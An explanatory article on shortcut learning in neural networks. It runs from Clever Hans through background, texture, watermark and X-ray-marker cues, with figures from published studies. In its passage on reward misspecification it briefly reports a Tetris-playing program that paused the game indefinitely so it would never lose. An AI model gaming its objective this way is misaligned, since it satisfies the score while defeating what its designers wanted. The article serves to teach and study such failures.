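# Shortcut learning and reliance on spurious cues in trained agents and classifiers

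## What shortcuts, cues and observation sets are

Shortcut learning is the tendency of trained systems, especially neural networks, to score well by using a rule their designers did not intend. A network meant to recognise cows may respond to the grass under them. It scores well as long as cows and grass appear together, but fails on a cow on a beach. A cue is a feature of the input that helps to predict the right output on the training data. Both the grass and the animal's shape are cues, and a good score alone does not show which of them the network depends on. Psychologists who study animals met this problem long before anyone trained a neural network.

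Clever Hans was a horse in early 1900s Germany that seemed to add, read, keep track of the date and name musical notes, answering by tapping a hoof. A commission looked for tricks in 1904 and found none, and Hans answered other people as well as his owner, Wilhelm von Osten. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that explained the performance. He had people show Hans cards with numbers on them. In some trials the questioner knew the number, and in the others nobody present did. Hans tapped correctly in 98% of the 42 trials with an informed questioner and in 8% of the 49 without one. He got 29 of 31 sums right when the questioners knew the total, and 3 of 31 when they did not. Pfungst then put large blinders on the horse. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner, and in only 2 of the 35 in which he could not.

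Hans was responding to people's posture. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When the count reached the number they expected, they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13, stayed bent until the count reached 20, and got 20 taps.

One failed test used von Osten's own blinders, which were so small that in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had looked around them. Hans was right in 72% of those doubtful trials. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it look as though the horse didn't need visual signs.

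In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) tell a similar story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by distinguishing similar colours, although rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint on the walls, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. This evidence is weaker than Pfungst's counted trials because it rests on a personal account. Nicholas Rawlins, who ran the Oxford laboratory where it happened, told one of the paper's authors about it in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in 2019.

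Cueing is still a problem in animal research. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that too many papers still got through peer review without proper controls for it. For machine learning, Geirhos and colleagues adapt a maxim of the psychologist Lloyd Morgan: we should not credit a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its performance well enough. The maxim only sets a burden of proof, and learning what a particular network does still requires the equivalent of Pfungst's trials.

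### Classifiers, agents and policies

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of categories. In most of the cases that follow, it is a neural network, which is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. Training runs labelled examples through the calculation and adjusts the numbers so that the outputs match the labels more often. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and it is hard to work out from the numbers.

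A reinforcement learning agent acts in an environment step by step, and training adjusts its parameters to favour actions that bring more reward. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* defines a policy as "a rule used by an agent to decide what actions to take". In the simplest notation, the action at time *t* is a function of the state of the world, *a*ₜ = μ(*s*ₜ). Often the agent receives only an observation *o*ₜ, such as the picture on a game screen, rather than the full state. Stanford's *RL Basics* therefore writes the policy as π(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ), the probability of each action given the observation, and adds earlier observations where a single one is not enough. Classifiers and policies both map an input to an output, and anything in the input can in principle affect the output.

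### Why an ordinary test cannot reveal a shortcut

Developers usually shuffle their data, train on one part and test on the rest. The test examples are new to the network but come from the same source as the training examples. Statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

Let *y* be the right answer, *c* the cue the designers wanted the network to use (the intended cue), and *s* some other cue. If *c* and *s* both point to *y* in everything the source produces, the rules "answer what *c* indicates" and "answer what *s* indicates" give identical outputs on every test example, and more examples from that source cannot distinguish them. If *s* instead points to *y* only 95% of the time, the rule that follows *s* scores 95%, which looks like the score of a good network that still fails on a few hard cases.

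Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with small pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. A classifier could sort these pictures correctly by at least three features: shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. A network of three fully connected layers classified new pictures of the same kind accurately, but it guessed at random when location no longer matched category, because it had learned to sort by location.

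From this they build a taxonomy of nested sets:

- The outermost set holds every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel, which is true of moons as well.
- Within it lie the rules that get the training examples right. Some of these work on nothing else.
- Within those lie the rules that also pass an i.i.d. test. Shape, location and pixel count are all here together.
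- The innermost set holds the rules that go on working as intended when conditions change, on what researchers call out-of-distribution, or o.o.d., data. For the stars and moons, that is the shape rule.

A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails the o.o.d. test. Geirhos and colleagues also define it in practical terms, as a rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but does not transfer to harder conditions, such as those of the real world.

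*Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the paper that three of its authors wrote for The Gradient, points out that shape and location both solve the training task, so there is no reason to expect the network to prefer shape. People prefer shape, but nothing in the training data favored it. The network's design helps determine which rule it learns. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have learned the location shortcut.

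A spurious cue predicts the right output in the training data but not in other conditions where the system is meant to work. Someone therefore has to specify which conditions count. Suppose a camera is used on a farm where the cows graze in a meadow and the horses stand in a sandy yard. Grass distinguishes cows from horses there, and relying on it causes few problems if the software never leaves the farm. If the same software is sold to a farm in a dry country, grass becomes a spurious cue, even though the training data hasn't changed. If the task is instead to find pictures of pasture, grass is the intended cue. Similarly, watching the questioner worked well for Hans as a way to get carrots, and it misled only people who wanted to know whether he could count. So nobody can tell from a data set alone which of its cues are spurious.

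### Listed, carried and used variables

A network can depend on a cue that its designer never thought of, so it helps to distinguish three properties of a variable. A variable is *listed* if the designer says the system can base its output on it. It is *carried* if someone could recover its value from the input, whether or not the designer listed it. It is *used* if changing it alone changes the network's output.

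Consider a photograph of a cow on grass. The designer's list names the shape of the animal and, somewhat hopefully, its age. The photograph carries the shape. It also carries the grass and the length of the shadows, which gives away roughly the time of day. If the picture is taken from far off, it may not carry the age at all. To find out whether the network uses the grass, keep the cow and replace the meadow with sand. If the answer changes, the background is a used variable. For a network that had learned nothing except the grass rule, the result would look like this:

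| Variable | Listed | Carried | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the animal | yes | yes | no |
| Age of the animal | yes | no | no |
| Grass | no | yes | yes |
| Time of day | no | yes | no |

The only safe inference between the columns is that a used variable must leave some trace in the input, because the input is the network's only source of information.

Von Osten's list for Hans would have included the spoken question, the numerals on the cards and the balls to be counted. The scene also contained the questioner's posture, which was the cue Hans used. Pfungst noted that, as far as he could judge, Hans never looked at the things he was supposed to be counting.

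Removing a variable from the list of observations does not remove its information from the input. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool at Amazon that had learned to favor men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the résumés still indicated gender in other ways, such as the names of all-women colleges.

The observation set is the full list of variables that, according to the designer, the system can base its output on. For an agent in a coin-collecting game, the set might consist of the positions of the agent, the walls and the coin, even though the policy receives a grid of pixels. The set is therefore a claim about the system, and it can be wrong by omitting something that the input contains or by including something that the trained network ignores. Influence diagrams represent such lists formally, with an arrow into a decision from each variable it can depend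 on, but the designer still chooses which arrows to draw.

### Overfitting, leakage and other neighbours

Plain overfitting shows up earlier than a shortcut does. An overfitted network gets its training examples right but fails on new examples from the same source, so an ordinary test reveals it.

The most famous story in this field mixes up shortcuts and overfitting. In the story, an army trained a network to spot tanks in photographs, and the network did perfectly until someone noticed that the pictures with tanks were taken in different weather from those without, and that the network had learned to detect the weather. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects the many versions, finds that they differ on almost everything. The tanks appear on sunny days in some versions and on cloudy days in others, and in one the difference is in how a laboratory developed the film. In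 some versions the network passes a test on held-back photographs but fails on a new set, which would be a shortcut. In others it fails on the held-back photographs, which would be overfitting.

No version of the story leads back to a primary source, and *Detecting Tanks* concludes that the event "probably never happened". The earliest printed version the essay traces is by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, from 1992, and the passage it quotes already calls the story a "legend". The most likely origin, though not established, is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In 2013 he recalled standing up after a talk on a tank detector about half a century earlier and suggesting that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had checked. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did build a tank recogniser for aerial photographs in the early 1960s, but it is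 a guess that Fredkin heard a talk about theirs. Kanal remembered the project as a success, and an early report from it describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness.

Something very similar did happen to Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher whom the essay quotes. His student workers photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, and the classifier learned the bubbles. The essay nevertheless argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger, and cites a 2011 comparison of image collections by Torralba and Efros. In that comparison, a car detector trained on one collection dropped from 57% to 36% when tested on another, well short of total failure. This is a fair argument against the idea that a system would learn only the weather, but a loss of more than a third is still what one would expect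 from a classifier that mixes valid cues with spurious ones. The detector was also an older kind of classifier, not a neural network.

Data leakage occurs when training includes information that will be missing at the time of use, such as a column of monthly salaries in a model meant to predict yearly ones, or when the same patient's X-rays end up in both the training and test sets. A leaked column can create a shortcut, but shortcuts can also arise without leakage. For example, the grass is in the photographs during both training and use, but during use it no longer goes together with cows.

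Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to change a network's answer. Geirhos and colleagues regard them as partly a result of shortcut learning, because the alterations act on faint patterns that help predict the category. However, a shortcut can also fail on an ordinary, unaltered picture.

In reward misspecification, the fault lies in the score. A program meant to play Tetris learned to pause the game so that it would never lose. Geirhos and colleagues count such loopholes among shortcuts, but they need a different remedy. Pausing satisfied the program's objective, and training on more varied games would not have changed that. The network that recognizes cows by the grass around them, however, has correct labels, and including enough cows on sand would make its rule less accurate on the training data.

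## Backgrounds and textures in image classifiers

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a test of ClarifAI, a commercial labelling service, on three photographs of cows. For cows in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For a third picture, also by the water, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

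Because three photographs are weak evidence, Beery and colleagues also ran a large test with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. Biologists often use hundreds of them in one study and sort the pictures by hand. A useful classifier would learn from a few sites and work at others. But a fixed camera records nearly the same background every time, and each site has its own mix of species, so the background helps predict which animal is in the picture.

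The test covered 20 sites in the American Southwest and 15 classes of animal. The researchers took a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and trained it further on 13,553 pictures from ten of the sites. They then tested it on pictures taken at the same ten sites on other days and on pictures from nine new sites. It misclassified 19.1% of the pictures from familiar sites and 41.0% of those from new ones.

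When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.1% at familiar sites and 19.6% at new ones. The gap between them shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate at new sites was still more than twice as high. The background probably explains part of the failure, but this experiment cannot show how much, because each box still contains some background and the lighting and camera also differ from site to site.

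### Objects on borrowed backgrounds

To isolate the background, an experimenter has to change it and leave the object alone. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with ImageNet pictures from nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. They cut out the objects and built several altered versions of the test set, including these:

- In *Only-BG-T*, a repeated strip of the surrounding scenery covers the object.
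- In *Mixed-Same*, the object stands on a background from another picture of its own class.
- In *Mixed-Rand*, the background comes from a class picked at random.
- In *Mixed-Next*, the background always comes from the next class on the list, so it consistently points to the wrong answer.

Networks trained only on backgrounds classified about 40–50% of pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so backgrounds contain a good deal of information about the class. This result alone doesn't show that a network uses the background when the object is also visible.

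Xiao and colleagues measured reliance on backgrounds by comparing accuracy on two sets of edited images. Mixed-Same places each object on a background from another image of the same class, and Mixed-Rand uses a background from a random class. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges that could cause errors, so they used Mixed-Same as the baseline instead of the original pictures. Accuracy was 13 to 22 percentage points lower on Mixed-Rand for networks trained on the dataset's nine classes, and 6 to 14 points lower for networks trained on all of ImageNet. The objects were intact in both sets, so the drop shows that the networks used the background to classify images.

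Even careful editing can leave a cue behind. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds still classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly, twice the rate expected from guessing. The size of the rectangle covering each missing object partly indicated the object's size.

The same paper reports two larger numbers that are harder to interpret. A network trained on ordinary pictures classified about 35% of them correctly in full but failed when the object was pasted onto a random background. Some of those failures probably come from the pasting itself. Among networks trained on the nine classes, accuracy fell by 6 to 11 points from the original pictures to Mixed-Same, even though the new background still matched the object's class.

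For 87.5% of objects, Xiao and colleagues found a background that made the classifier answer with the background's class. One insect background made it label 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. The researchers searched for these worst cases. On random backgrounds, networks trained on the nine classes were still right 54% to 78% of the time.

When Xiao and colleagues varied the size of a training set sixteenfold, the gap between the two mixed sets hardly changed, as one would expect if the extra pictures repeat the same pairing of objects and scenery. Training on Mixed-Rand raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 17.3 points but lowered it on the original pictures. Standard networks with higher ImageNet scores were better at classifying from the background alone, but they also coped better when the background was wrong. The researchers could not fully explain why networks trained on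 all of ImageNet depended on backgrounds less than those trained on the nine classes.

### Waterbirds, landbirds and wolves

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds in which they controlled how strongly backgrounds correlate with classes, which nobody did for ImageNet. They took photographs from a collection of bird species and labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They then cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a photograph of either water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest).

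In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against a water background and 95% of landbirds against a land background. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The training set has 4,795 pictures, with 56 in the smallest group. The other counts below are estimates based on these figures and the 95% split.

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | about 1,060 | 56 |
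| Landbird | about 180 | about 3,490 |

*Just Train Twice* (2021), a later paper that uses the dataset, calls the common pairings of bird and background majority groups and the rare ones minority groups. In the test set, half the birds of each class are on water and half on land, so there are enough pictures to measure accuracy on the minority groups reliably. These groups serve as a conflict test, because each bird appears against the background typical of the other class.

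Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on these pictures. Its average accuracy on new pictures was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data. Its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%, where random guessing would give 50%. Researchers call this second figure worst-group accuracy, and the paper mainly presents a training method that raises it. The network had classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had fit the exceptions without learning a rule that worked reliably on new ones.

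The shortcut is clearer in a shorter training run. After one pass through the data, the network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group. A rule that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% on the minority groups, so the early network was close to a detector of water and forest.

The best-known example of a classifier relying on background distinguishes wolves from huskies by the snow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin built it deliberately for *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), to test whether people could spot a bad classifier. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of an existing network. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

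The researchers showed ten predictions from the wolf-husky classifier to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the other two misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and only 12 mentioned the snow or the background as a possible cue. The researchers then added explanations from their own method, LIME, which marks the parts of a picture that most affected a prediction. After that, 3 students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

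This example doesn't show how often classifiers learn to rely on snow without being set up to, because the researchers chose the pictures to produce that result. It is better evidence about how well people check classifiers. More than half of a trained audience failed to name the cue while looking at both conflict cases, though the sample was small, with only 27 students.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

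A cue can also lie on the object itself. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether image networks recognise objects mostly by texture, meaning the repeating surface pattern of fur, skin or metal. Many researchers had assumed that networks instead assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

Researchers first removed texture from the images. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and on line drawings of edges. But these images look very unlike the photographs the networks had trained on, which could explain the poor scores. So the researchers made more natural-looking pictures in which the shape matched one category and the texture matched another.

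Researchers used a style-transfer program to combine a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin. The program adjusted the pixels of a new image until its layout matched the cat and the statistics of its surface patterns matched the skin. The resulting image had the cat's outline, ears and legs, covered in wrinkled grey skin. ResNet-50 had labelled the original photograph a tabby cat, but its top label for the new image was Indian elephant, at 63.9%.

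The full test had 1,280 such images in 16 categories, which the researchers generated from pictures that all four networks under test had classified correctly. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and chose a category, with instructions that there was no right or wrong answer. Shape bias counts only the answers that match either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

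If an observer answers "cat" (the shape) 30 times, "elephant" (the texture) 10 times and something else 60 times, the shape bias is 75%, because the calculation excludes the 60 other answers. Shape bias therefore measures the observer's preference between the two cues, not how well the observer recognises either one. Many of these images were hard for both people and networks.

| Observer | Shape bias |
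|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised images | 81% |

For the last row, Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every photograph in ImageNet with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the category while the overall shape mostly survived. The test images came from a different style-transfer program, so the network couldn't succeed by getting used to one program's output. The network's design stayed the same, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%.

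Small patches of texture were enough for a respectable score on ImageNet, which helps explain why the ordinary network came to rely on texture. The researchers tested a modified ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from patches 9 pixels wide, too small to contain the shape of an object. The right category was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10.0% of the stylised ones. An unrestricted network reached 79.0% on the stylised pictures.

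The network trained on stylised images was also more robust to most kinds of visual noise and distortion, with the exception of blurring, even though it had never trained on them. However, its accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of picture and then again on ordinary ones eliminated this drop, giving 76.7% accuracy.

### Where current models stand

Vision models have changed a great deal since the four networks in that test were built. Recent work still finds differences between networks and people, although these differences are harder to sum up in one number.

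*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) tested five top-performing networks on computer-generated objects with substituted textures. When only the outer contour indicated the shape, the networks identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, giving a shape bias of about 56%. The ordinary networks tested in 2018 all scored lower, but on different images, so the difference does not measure progress.

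People in the same study identified the shape in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* notes that people were told to name one cue or the other, while the networks only assigned probabilities. The human figures therefore measure ability, not preference. Even so, people identified the shape more often than the networks identified either cue.

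The largest recent comparison, by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University, appeared in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks with varied designs and training methods. Some images were black silhouettes, and some were patches of texture without an outline. In others, many small copies of an object filled the frame, which kept the internal detail but destroyed the overall outline. No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people on the silhouettes.

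This is strong evidence that the difference is widespread, but weaker evidence about its cause. A network may fail on a black shape because such shapes were rare in its training data, an objection that Geirhos and colleagues raised against their own silhouettes and that applies here too. A survey of existing networks cannot establish whether a different training set would close the gap, although *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) presents the gap as structural and not fixable.

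Researchers disagree about whether texture bias comes from the training data or the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that ImageNet had induced the bias, since new data alone had reversed it. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that the bias comes from the design of convolutional networks and that neither more data nor altered images will fix it. If the bias is measured by which of two cues a network prefers, that position is hard to reconcile with the jump in shape-based decisions from 22% to 81%.

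Kayyam has a better case on whether a network grasps the whole shape. Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, found that networks could use short pieces of outline but were not very sensitive to how the pieces fit together. A network that recognised a cat by the curve of one ear would still count as using shape in the conflict test. Recognising the stylised pictures does require more than tiny patches, but a network could combine evidence over a wider area and still not represent the outline as a person does.

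Newer tests are therefore designed to measure shape recognition directly. *ShapeY* (Nam, Rios and Mel, 2026) uses 68,200 grey images of 200 objects, seen from many viewpoints, to test how well a network can match them by shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) argues that the choice between shape and texture is artificial, and that a robust system would combine local texture with the overall arrangement of parts.

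Researchers have also applied the conflict test to vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compares these models with ordinary vision models and with people of different ages. It puts the low end of the human range at 88%, the average for children aged four to six. Its main result is that training modelled on human visual development produces shape-based vision, which again suggests that training can change the preference substantially.

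A model with a high shape score can still depend on backgrounds, because it may respond to both an object's outline and the scenery around it. Background reliance therefore needs its own test. *WildIng* (2026) uses the Terra Incognita images, together with others from the African savanna, to test a model designed to handle a change of region. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) includes control images that show the object on plain black, plain white or random noise, so that only the object can support the answer.

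### When using the background is a fault

A classifier can reasonably use more than the object itself. Ducks spend more time on water than most songbirds do, so a blurred shape on a lake is more likely to be a duck. Xiao and colleagues point out that people also use backgrounds as context, and may need them when an object is blurry or distorted. When a camera-trap picture is difficult to label, biologists look for context in the frames before and after it.

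The Waterbirds training set shows how much a background can help a classifier. It has about 62 landbirds on land for every waterbird on land. Suppose a photograph is poor, and the visible parts of the bird are 20 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. If the background is land, the odds are still 62 to 20, or about 3 to 1, that the bird is a landbird. A classifier that ignored the background would answer "waterbird" and be wrong in about three out of four such cases.

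If the same mix of birds appears on backgrounds chosen at random, the forest is no longer evidence of a landbird. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by only about 3.3 to 1 overall, so the same evidence from the bird now favors "waterbird" by about 6 to 1. Relying on the forest gave the more likely answer in the training set, but it now leads the same classifier to the less likely answer for the same bird.

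On one view, a classifier's reliance on the background is a fault only if the background's relation to the object does not hold where people will use the system. Camera-trap classifiers are a clear example of this fault, since they are meant to work at sites that were not in their training data.

The opposing view is that a system built to recognise objects should rely on the object whenever it is clearly visible. If the visible parts of the bird favour a waterbird by 1,000 to 1, the background should hardly matter, even in the training set. People can recognise the objects in most ImageNet pictures without help, but networks still misclassified many of these pictures when the background changed. Xiao and colleagues infer that networks rely on backgrounds more than people do, but they base this on how recognisable the objects are, not on a test of people with the same pictures.

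A classifier that relies on habitat does well on ordinary sightings but fails when an animal turns up somewhere unusual, which may be the sighting a biologist most wants to know about. Such sightings are rare, so they have little effect on an average score.

The calculation supports much of both answers. A classifier should give some weight to good evidence from the background, but less as its view of the object improves, and none where the pairing of object and background no longer holds. The networks in these experiments often failed to make one of these adjustments. The same reasoning applies to texture. Elephant skin is excellent evidence of an elephant in ordinary photographs, and a cat with elephant skin has no clearly correct label. Relying on texture becomes a practical problem when noise or bad weather spoils the surface pattern but leaves the outline intact.

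The designer's list of cues the classifier uses can be wrong even when the background causes no errors. Suppose the list names only the birds' bodies, and the classifier works at a lake where the waterbirds never leave the water. If replacing the lake with a forest would change the classifier's answers, the list is wrong, however accurate the answers are at the lake.

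## Watermarks, scanner marks and camera traces

Some variables in a photograph are easier to overlook than the grass around a cow, such as a photographer's name in small print in the corner or the settings a camera used to compress the file. Designers rarely list these variables, but they affect the pixels and can correlate with the right answer just as scenery does.

Researchers can show that an image contains information about a variable, such as the hospital that took an X-ray, by training a classifier to predict it. A network trained to detect pneumonia may still ignore that information. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to change the traces of the hospital in the images, or how those traces relate to the disease, and see whether the network behaves differently. People often mistake evidence that a variable can be recovered from an image for evidence that a network uses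 it.

### The tag on the horses

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare programs that recognise 20 kinds of object, including horses, boats and cars. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two such programs, a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that describes small patches of a picture by their edges, summarises the patches statistically and applies a linear rule to the summary. The two programs recognised horses almost equally well. Their average precision, which measures how well a program ranks pictures with horses above pictures without them, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

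The researchers then used a method that works backwards from a program's output score and divides it among the pixels to produce a heatmap. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. The researchers then found similar tags in about a fifth of the collection's horse pictures, which nobody had noticed for almost a decade. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the pictures came from an automatic crawl of Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and that the horse pictures in particular often had a watermark.

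A heatmap only suggests which parts of a picture a classifier uses, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited some pictures. When they erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled it "horse". These edits show that the classifier used the tag. They cover only a few pictures rather than the whole test set, but the average heatmap for all horse pictures was also strongest at the bottom and in the lower left corner. The tag can't have been the only cue, since most horse pictures lack one. Many of those show riding competitions, and the classifier responded to the hurdles.

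Erasing the horse tag left the answer of the neural network in this comparison almost unchanged, although the tag is sometimes cited as an example of what neural networks do. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this partly to the network's earlier training on ImageNet, which is much larger and more varied and has horse-like classes such as zebras. The Fisher vector classifier also divided each picture into regions and described them separately, which made it easy to give one corner a large weight.

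The network had a shortcut of its own. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the border pixels. On pictures of aeroplanes this usually produced a strip of plain blue, which the network used to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding method strongly affected its output. The researchers missed the shortcut when they looked through the heatmaps by eye, and found it only with a program that sorts heatmaps into groups. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) has since developed this approach further. Inspecting the original photographs carefully would not have revealed the cue, because the researchers' own software had added it.

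### The watermark on the cartons

Many training pictures in ImageNet's "carton" class have watermarks in Chinese characters across the middle. The characters name a carton factory or someone to contact there. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) credits an earlier study with finding that VGG-16, a widely used network, relied on these watermarks to recognise cartons.

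In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) measured how common this reliance is. They took ImageNet's validation pictures, normally used for testing, and laid a transparent watermark repeating the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times over the centre of each one. The networks had never seen this text in the carton pictures, but it still affected their predictions, so they were responding to the presence of a watermark and not to what it spelled.

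The accuracy of ResNet-50, the standard network from the background and texture experiments, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. This commonly quoted drop overstates how much the network relies on the watermark to identify cartons, because a mark across the middle of a picture also hides part of the object. The average probability that the network gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, compared with the 26.7-point loss in accuracy. Some of the remaining errors may involve other classes, since *Mark My Words* (2023) found that Chinese watermarks affect a significant number of ImageNet classes besides cartons.

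The results for the carton pictures themselves are more convincing. The watermark raised ResNet-50's accuracy on them from 48% to 88%. Covering part of a box should make it harder to recognise, unless the model treats the cover as evidence for a box. The gain therefore shows that ResNet-50 uses the watermark. Li and colleagues found the same for every model they tested, and some of their results are below. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, classified the ImageNet pictures in this test without any training on ImageNet's labels.

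| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Change over all classes | Change on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L/16) | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million web pictures from LAION | 72.7% | −4.9 | +12 |
| CLIP, trained on 2 billion web pictures from LAION | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |
| Average of all models tested | 78.6% | −10.7 | +26.7 |

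More data did not stop the models from relying on the watermark, probably because LAION, a huge collection of captioned web pictures, also contains watermarked cartons. For the two CLIP models in the table, the watermark mattered mainly when the picture already showed a carton. Over all classes, it raised the probability they gave to "carton" by only 0.03 points.

Ordinary testing did hint at the problem. None of the carton images in the validation set has a watermark, and ResNet-50 scored 48% on them, far below its overall accuracy. But cartons are only one of a thousand classes, so even a complete failure on them would lower overall accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

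### Which hospital took the X-ray

Technicians often place a metal letter next to a patient to mark the left or right side of the X-ray, and hospitals use different styles of letter. Hospitals' machines and software also produce slightly different images. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied whether such differences affect diagnosis, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University.

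A network identified whether X-rays came from the NIH or Mount Sinai with more than 99.9% accuracy. A pneumonia classifier could use the hospital as a shortcut, because 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH.

The researchers scored their networks by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the combined data from the two hospitals, ranking patients only by hospital, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gives an AUC of 0.861. The pneumonia network trained on data from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

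The drop in Indiana may mean that the network had been using the hospital as a cue, but differences between hospitals in patients, machines and labelling practices could also lower a score. To test this further, Zech and colleagues selected training pictures so that pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or ten times as common at one as at the other. The tenfold difference improved the network's results at the training hospitals but not in Indiana, as one would expect if the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia. The study shows directly that the hospital can be identified from the pictures and gives strong evidence that the network used this information, but it doesn't show which mark or scanner difference was responsible.

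Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers often trained networks on data with an even stronger link between source and disease. They took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from an older one, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks this way in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*. The networks had an AUC above 0.99 on new X-rays from the same sources but only about 0.7 on X-rays from elsewhere.

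Heatmaps highlighted the side markers and edges of the X-rays as well as the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between X-rays with and without COVID-19, and the network's scores shifted. This shows that the network used the markers, because the lungs stayed the same. Li and colleagues cite this work and describe the loss of accuracy after removing cues such as hospital tags as significant.

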